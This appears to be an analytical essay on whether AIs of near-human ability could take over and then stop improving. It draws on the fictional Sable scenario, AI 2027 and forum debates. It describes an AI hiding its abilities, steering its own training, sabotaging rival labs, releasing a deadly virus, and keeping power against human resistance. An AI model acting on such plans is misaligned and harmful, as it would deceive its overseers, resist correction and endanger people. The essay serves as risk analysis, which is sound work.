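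After about five months, Sable's main concern is that people will build a competing AI. It corrupts other companies' training runs, creates scandals, turns researchers against their employers and introduces small faults into chips. It cannot reach some military laboratories because their networks have no outside connection. Sable therefore arranges the release of a virus that gives people up to 12 kinds of cancer, and its instances then design the cures. Within six months, a tenth of the world's population is dead, including a disproportionate number of AI researchers. Resistance to automation disappears because there are too few workers left.

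Sable still needs people to run its infrastructure, and it chose a virus that would let it decide whom to save. Factories gradually produce robots to replace the workers who die. Three years after leaving Galvanic's laboratory, Sable understands how its own mind works. It rewrites itself, does so again, and quickly becomes superintelligent. The plateau in the story ends once Sable can improve itself without losing its goals, as Salib's argument would predict.

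However, Sable is more capable than the human-level AI that Salib has in mind. In passages from the book collected in AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Sable could have proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics, but chose not to because the proof would have attracted attention. An AI of that ability could be far above the takeover level, so its success is little evidence of whether an AI with the skills of an average person would succeed.

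Sable also gets around its distrust of successors by building versions of itself that are better than it in one narrow field but "lobotomized so as to follow orders". One of these designs the virus. If a reluctant AI can make obedient specialists, a plateau in its general ability would not limit what it could do in biology or weapons design. The AI would still have to be sure that they would obey, which is the difficulty Gans raised about specialists in gaining power.

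Before it escapes, Sable influences its own training. It expects Galvanic to reinforce whatever thoughts helped it solve certain mathematical problems, so it repeats the thoughts it wants later versions to have. Sable can therefore use training to pass on a plan, but not to become more intelligent without changing its goals. A real AI might likewise be able to align successors that differ from it slightly, but not ones that differ more.

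AI in Context made a video that retells the story with an AI more like current language models. In the video, Sable reasons in words, runs as many separate copies and adjusts its own weights. AI in Context changed the story partly to show that a similar scenario needs no major breakthrough in how AI works.

Neither version is evidence that a takeover would succeed, because the writers decided what would happen. In *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*, Yudkowsky and Soares call the scenario especially slow and consider it entirely plausible that Sable could have become superintelligent as soon as Galvanic told it to improve itself. *Contra Collier on IABIED*, a defence of their book, explains that they kept superintelligence out of the story until humanity had lost to show that their argument does not need it. They present humanity's defeat by superintelligent AI as a prediction,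 but not the plateau or any other part of the story.

### Whether taking power is easier than safe self-improvement

The story assumes that an AI can take over the world before it can improve itself safely. KvmanThinking (2025) also argued that takeover would come first, in a question on the forum LessWrong titled *Shouldn't taking over the world be easier than recursively self-improving*. An AI that wants to become more intelligent while keeping its values has to understand its own mind, which probably requires a lot of difficult philosophy. By the time it can do that, it should be clever enough to take over without improving itself. On this view, the AI's reluctance would not protect people from a takeover, but the AI would depend on human researchers to make it capable of one.

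Another contributor, Josh Snider, agreed about the order but expected developers to make AIs improve themselves anyway. A third, faul_sname, argued that if most AIs held back, the successor would come from an AI that did not care about its values or wrongly believed the successor would share them. KvmanThinking replied that any AI with goals would want its successor to pursue them. Zac Hatfield-Dodds asked why anyone should be so confident that AIs that can improve themselves would be strongly committed to preserving their values.

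An AI whose aims change with each instruction has little reason to avoid building a successor with different aims, or to seize power for the sake of its present ones. A plateau therefore requires AIs with lasting goals, and those AIs must gain control before an AI that is indifferent to its successor's aims builds something stronger.

KvmanThinking's comparison is also uncertain, because taking power and aligning a successor are hard in different ways. People respond to an attempt to take power, and an AI that failed would probably not get a second chance. An AI doing alignment research has no comparable opponent and can repeat an experiment that goes wrong. But there are many routes to power, some of them crude, while an AI may need to understand trained systems thoroughly before it can give one the goals it wants.

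A related dispute is over whether people could safely use AIs to do alignment research. Some forum contributors argue that an AI able to solve alignment would be better than human experts in several fields, and that if it ran as fast and in as many copies as today's models, it could already take over. They add that it would spend so much time studying the motives of AIs that it would notice its own. They think the range of ability in which an AI could solve alignment but not rebel is very narrow, if it exists at all, and that competing companies would rush past it.

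Their opponents reply that an AI can be useful without solving the whole problem. Developers could get good work from a misaligned AI while preventing it from doing harm. They would then only need to align systems slightly better than top human experts, which may be much easier than aligning a vast superintelligence. But one defender of this plan accepts that AIs trusted to run all safety research would almost by definition be able to take over.

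AI agents have outperformed human researchers at correcting known alignment failures, and nothing in their results suggests that they could have taken power. This supports the optimists' view that AI can partly help with alignment before it is able to take over. A full solution might require much more general ability. A plateau is possible only if an AI becomes able to take over before it finds that solution. An AI that found the solution first could build a loyal successor and leave the takeover to it, as Agent-4 does in *AI 2027*.

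### Numbers, speed and coordination

One average person could not take over the world, so AIs of average human ability would need other advantages, such as speed. *The Problem* points out that transistors can switch at least ten million times faster than neurons can fire. AIs already write text and code much faster than people do, though they don't think ten million times faster, because a model performs an enormous number of operations for every word it produces.

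In the passages that AI in Context quotes, Sable thinks in *vectors*, long lists of numbers, and produces 100 of them a second on each of 200,000 GPUs. The book compares this with a person thinking at 200 words a minute. If a vector is worth one word, Sable thinks 30 times as fast as a person on each GPU, and all the GPUs together match six million people. The 2,000 GPUs that Sable obtains after its escape would match only 60,000 people.

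*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, describes one company running 300,000 copies of Agent-4 in September 2027, each at about 50 times human speed. That is equivalent to 15 million people, or about 0.2% of the world's population. A different model or a different use of the chips would change this estimate considerably.

Fast thinking helps less when a plan depends on slow events in the physical world. If a share f of the work has to happen at ordinary speed and the AI does the rest k times as fast, the whole plan goes faster by a factor of

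1 / (f + (1 − f)/k).

If k is 50, an AI finishes about eight times sooner when a tenth of the work is physical, but only about twice as soon when half of it is. Stealing passwords or influencing an election can be almost entirely digital, but building a robot factory takes substantial physical work. AIs would therefore have their greatest advantage early in a takeover and might lose much of it when they had to replace human labour.

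The copies would also have to work together. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did so without anyone planning it, but fewer than two thirds of the 1,200 on their message board joined the attack. A takeover would require far more discipline over a much longer period, and copies that hesitated could give the plan away.

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that the number of independent AIs would make much difference. In *Why did you tell a story with only one AI*, they write that a coordinating group could take power the same way as Sable, the AI in their story, but that a story with several factions would be harder to write. They also suspect that there is a threshold beyond which an AI can develop its own technologies. They compare it to the threshold in a nuclear reaction, which dies out if each neutron produces 0.98 new ones and explodes if each produces 1.02. If the level of ability needed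 for takeover is a threshold of this kind, an AI could stop improving just below or just above it, and tests of its ability might barely distinguish the two cases.

Asterisk's *More Was Possible*, a critical review of the book, notes that most other researchers worried about AI are less convinced that a single system will rapidly overpower humanity. Even supporters of *AI 2027* expect several competing AIs to become more capable and more interested in power over years. People would then have many chances to catch them before they could succeed.

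The Spanish conquest of large American empires is better evidence that a society can fall during a catastrophe than that human-level AIs could defeat a healthy one. A few hundred soldiers began the conquest, so people sometimes cite it as proof that modest advantages in technology and strategy are enough for a small group to defeat a much larger one. But the conquerors also had local allies, and European diseases killed a large part of the population. Sable also relies on an epidemic, which may not be a coincidence.

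### What the AIs would need from people

Human-level AIs run on chips that people made, and they depend on people to maintain their data centres and supply their electricity. Workers at a power station can cut off a data centre's power without understanding anything about AI. For a takeover to last, the AIs would have to prevent this by controlling the workers or doing without them.

Human rulers also depend on the labour of others, but that dependence has seldom been enough to remove them. Each worker may be afraid to act alone, and many may not know that others want to act. An AI could exploit the same problem by paying people, threatening them or hiding who was giving the orders. In the story, Sable takes jobs under false identities and acquires its robots through a human intermediary. If hospitals, banks and food suppliers relied on the same AIs, people who switched the AIs off would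 seriously harm themselves.

Chip production is harder to control by deception. It needs specialised machines, pure materials and experienced engineers in several countries, and a violent takeover could easily disrupt it. If 10% of the AI's remaining chips failed each year and nobody replaced them, half would be gone in less than seven years and 88% after 20. The AI could make its chips last longer by running fewer copies of itself, but each copy it gave up would reduce its capacity to watch people and repair its equipment.

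These needs suggest that AIs could become able to win a conflict well before they could keep what they had won. Reaching the takeover level requires both abilities. Every factory or power station that people automate for ordinary commercial reasons lowers that level.

### Whether a plateau could last

To stay in power without improving, an AI has to keep everyone else below its own level, because even a slow human project would eventually overtake it if research continued elsewhere. Large training runs are fairly easy to find because they need many chips and a lot of electricity, but new methods can reduce the number of chips required. Suppose building a stronger AI takes 100,000 chips when the plateau begins. If hidden researchers made training 1.5 times as efficient each year, half the recent pace, they would need only about 1,700 chips after ten years.

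The AI would therefore have to suppress ideas as well as hardware. It could watch people who knew machine learning, restrict computers or destroy the factories that made advanced chips, though destroying the factories would also cut off its own supply. Salib adds in a footnote that reluctant AIs might try especially hard to stop humans from building systems that could not recognise the danger of improving themselves, since such systems would have no reservations about doing it.

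The AI's own copies could be another threat. If each of a million copies had a one-in-a-million chance of deciding to build a successor, there would be a 63% chance that at least one did. The others could watch for this, and a single copy would find it hard to collect enough chips unnoticed. But Salib notes that large organisations such as companies and governments often behave in ways none of their members intended. A million copies might drift into a policy no single copy would have chosen.

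A plateau would be even less stable if the copies had self-referential goals. Each would want power for itself, and the copies might turn on one another once humans were no longer a common enemy. Plateaus are therefore more likely to last if the AIs care about the state of the world than if each cares only about what it does.

In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued that advanced AI would make it possible to store a detailed description of an institution's values without loss, and to run an institution that competently pursued those values for millions of years, perhaps even trillions. Human institutions change partly because their members die and the next generation interprets the rules differently. A digital mind need not die, and others can compare it with a stored original.

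An AI that does not improve could use part of this method immediately. It does not need to write down its goals, because an exact copy of its weights contains them, and a computer can check that two copies are identical without knowing what the weights mean. Aligning a successor is hard because the successor differs from the AI that builds it, and a plateau avoids this problem by keeping the same AI in power.

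However, an AI whose weights stay the same may still behave differently when the world around it changes. The agent that collected useless keys had not changed between training and testing, but its surroundings had. An AI that took power would be in circumstances very different from those in which it learned its goals, and it might act in ways it had not predicted. Copies with different memories could also come to disagree. The AI could regularly restart them from the original, but it would then lose most of what they had learned about keeping control.

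Finnveden and his co-authors considered what sufficiently advanced AI would make possible, but an AI stuck near human ability might lack the skill to build such durable institutions, at least at first. It would have to keep its power plants, chip factories and surveillance working for decades with abilities that humans could still match. A lasting plateau is therefore more plausible well above human ability than at the level where Salib expects the AIs to stop.

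### How a plateau might end

Once an AI was secure, it would have the time and computing power to study successor alignment. If it solved the problem, it would no longer have a reason to fear improving itself. The plateau would then have only delayed an intelligence explosion that served the AI's goals. In the Sable story the delay lasts three years, but a writer could as easily have chosen three months or thirty years.

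The AI might not need a complete solution to alignment. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* suggests that each generation of AIs would have to align only a slightly more capable successor. AIs might also find it easier than humans to interpret another AI's mind, because the two might "think" in the same language. The post offers this as a reason for hope about trustworthy AIs, but the method would work equally well for a misaligned AI in power. Errors could still build up over many small steps, so the AI would want each step to be very reliable.

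Holding power securely could also make the AI more patient. If taking power cut its risk of being replaced from 5% a month, as in the earlier example, to 0.01%, an AI with a 90% chance of aligning a successor would keep waiting as long as another month of research raised that chance by about a hundredth of a percentage point. It could wait until it was almost certain of success before building a successor, which might take far longer than the original pause.

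Human resistance could end the plateau. If the AI feared that a hidden laboratory was about to overtake it, it would again risk being replaced, and it might gamble on a successor that it had not fully aligned. People would then face a more capable AI sooner than if they had not resisted. That successor might also attack the old AI, but people would have no reason to expect it to treat them better.

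Some AIs might never want a successor. If an AI's goals were modest enough to achieve with its present abilities, more intelligence would bring it little benefit and some risk. For such an AI, g would already be close to 1 without any solution to alignment, and the plateau could last for as long as its hardware kept working and it stayed in control.

### What people could still do

Life under an AI of roughly human ability could be as bad as life under a superintelligence, because cruelty and indifference require no special intelligence. The main difference is the chance of reversing the situation.

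| People's source of leverage | Under an AI stuck near human ability | Under a far more capable AI | What would remove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour | The AI needs workers for power, repairs and chip production | The AI can probably replace them | Enough robots to run and repair the whole supply chain |
| Understanding | People can follow its plans and notice its mistakes | People may not recognise a plan until it succeeds | Monitoring that prevents people from sharing what they notice |
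| Research | A hidden group might build a stronger AI or find a weakness in this one | The AI can probably anticipate most of what they try | Loss of the necessary knowledge, people or chips |
| Numbers | Billions of people can act in more places than the AI can watch | The AI can watch and influence far more of them | Mass deaths, or dependence on the AI for food and medicine |

The research in the table's research row could help or backfire. A group that built a stronger AI to overthrow the one in power would have to solve alignment first, or it would only replace one misaligned ruler with another. Finding a way to shut down the AI in power would be safer.

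A plateau helps people only while they can use these sources of leverage. Suppose that each year they have a 3% chance of regaining control, and the AI has a 10% chance of solving successor alignment, after which people can no longer regain control. People would then regain control first in about 23% of cases. If the AI's yearly chance were 1%, they would do so in 75% of cases. The difficulty of successor alignment, which kept the AI from improving, would therefore also give people more time to regain control.

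But their own chance would probably not stay at 3%. An AI in power could use the plateau to build robots. At first it would need human workers, so it would have a reason to keep many of them alive. Sable saves people as workers and lets their numbers fall as robots take over the work. An AI that no longer needed human workers could be almost as hard to remove as a superintelligence, even though its own abilities had not improved since it took power.
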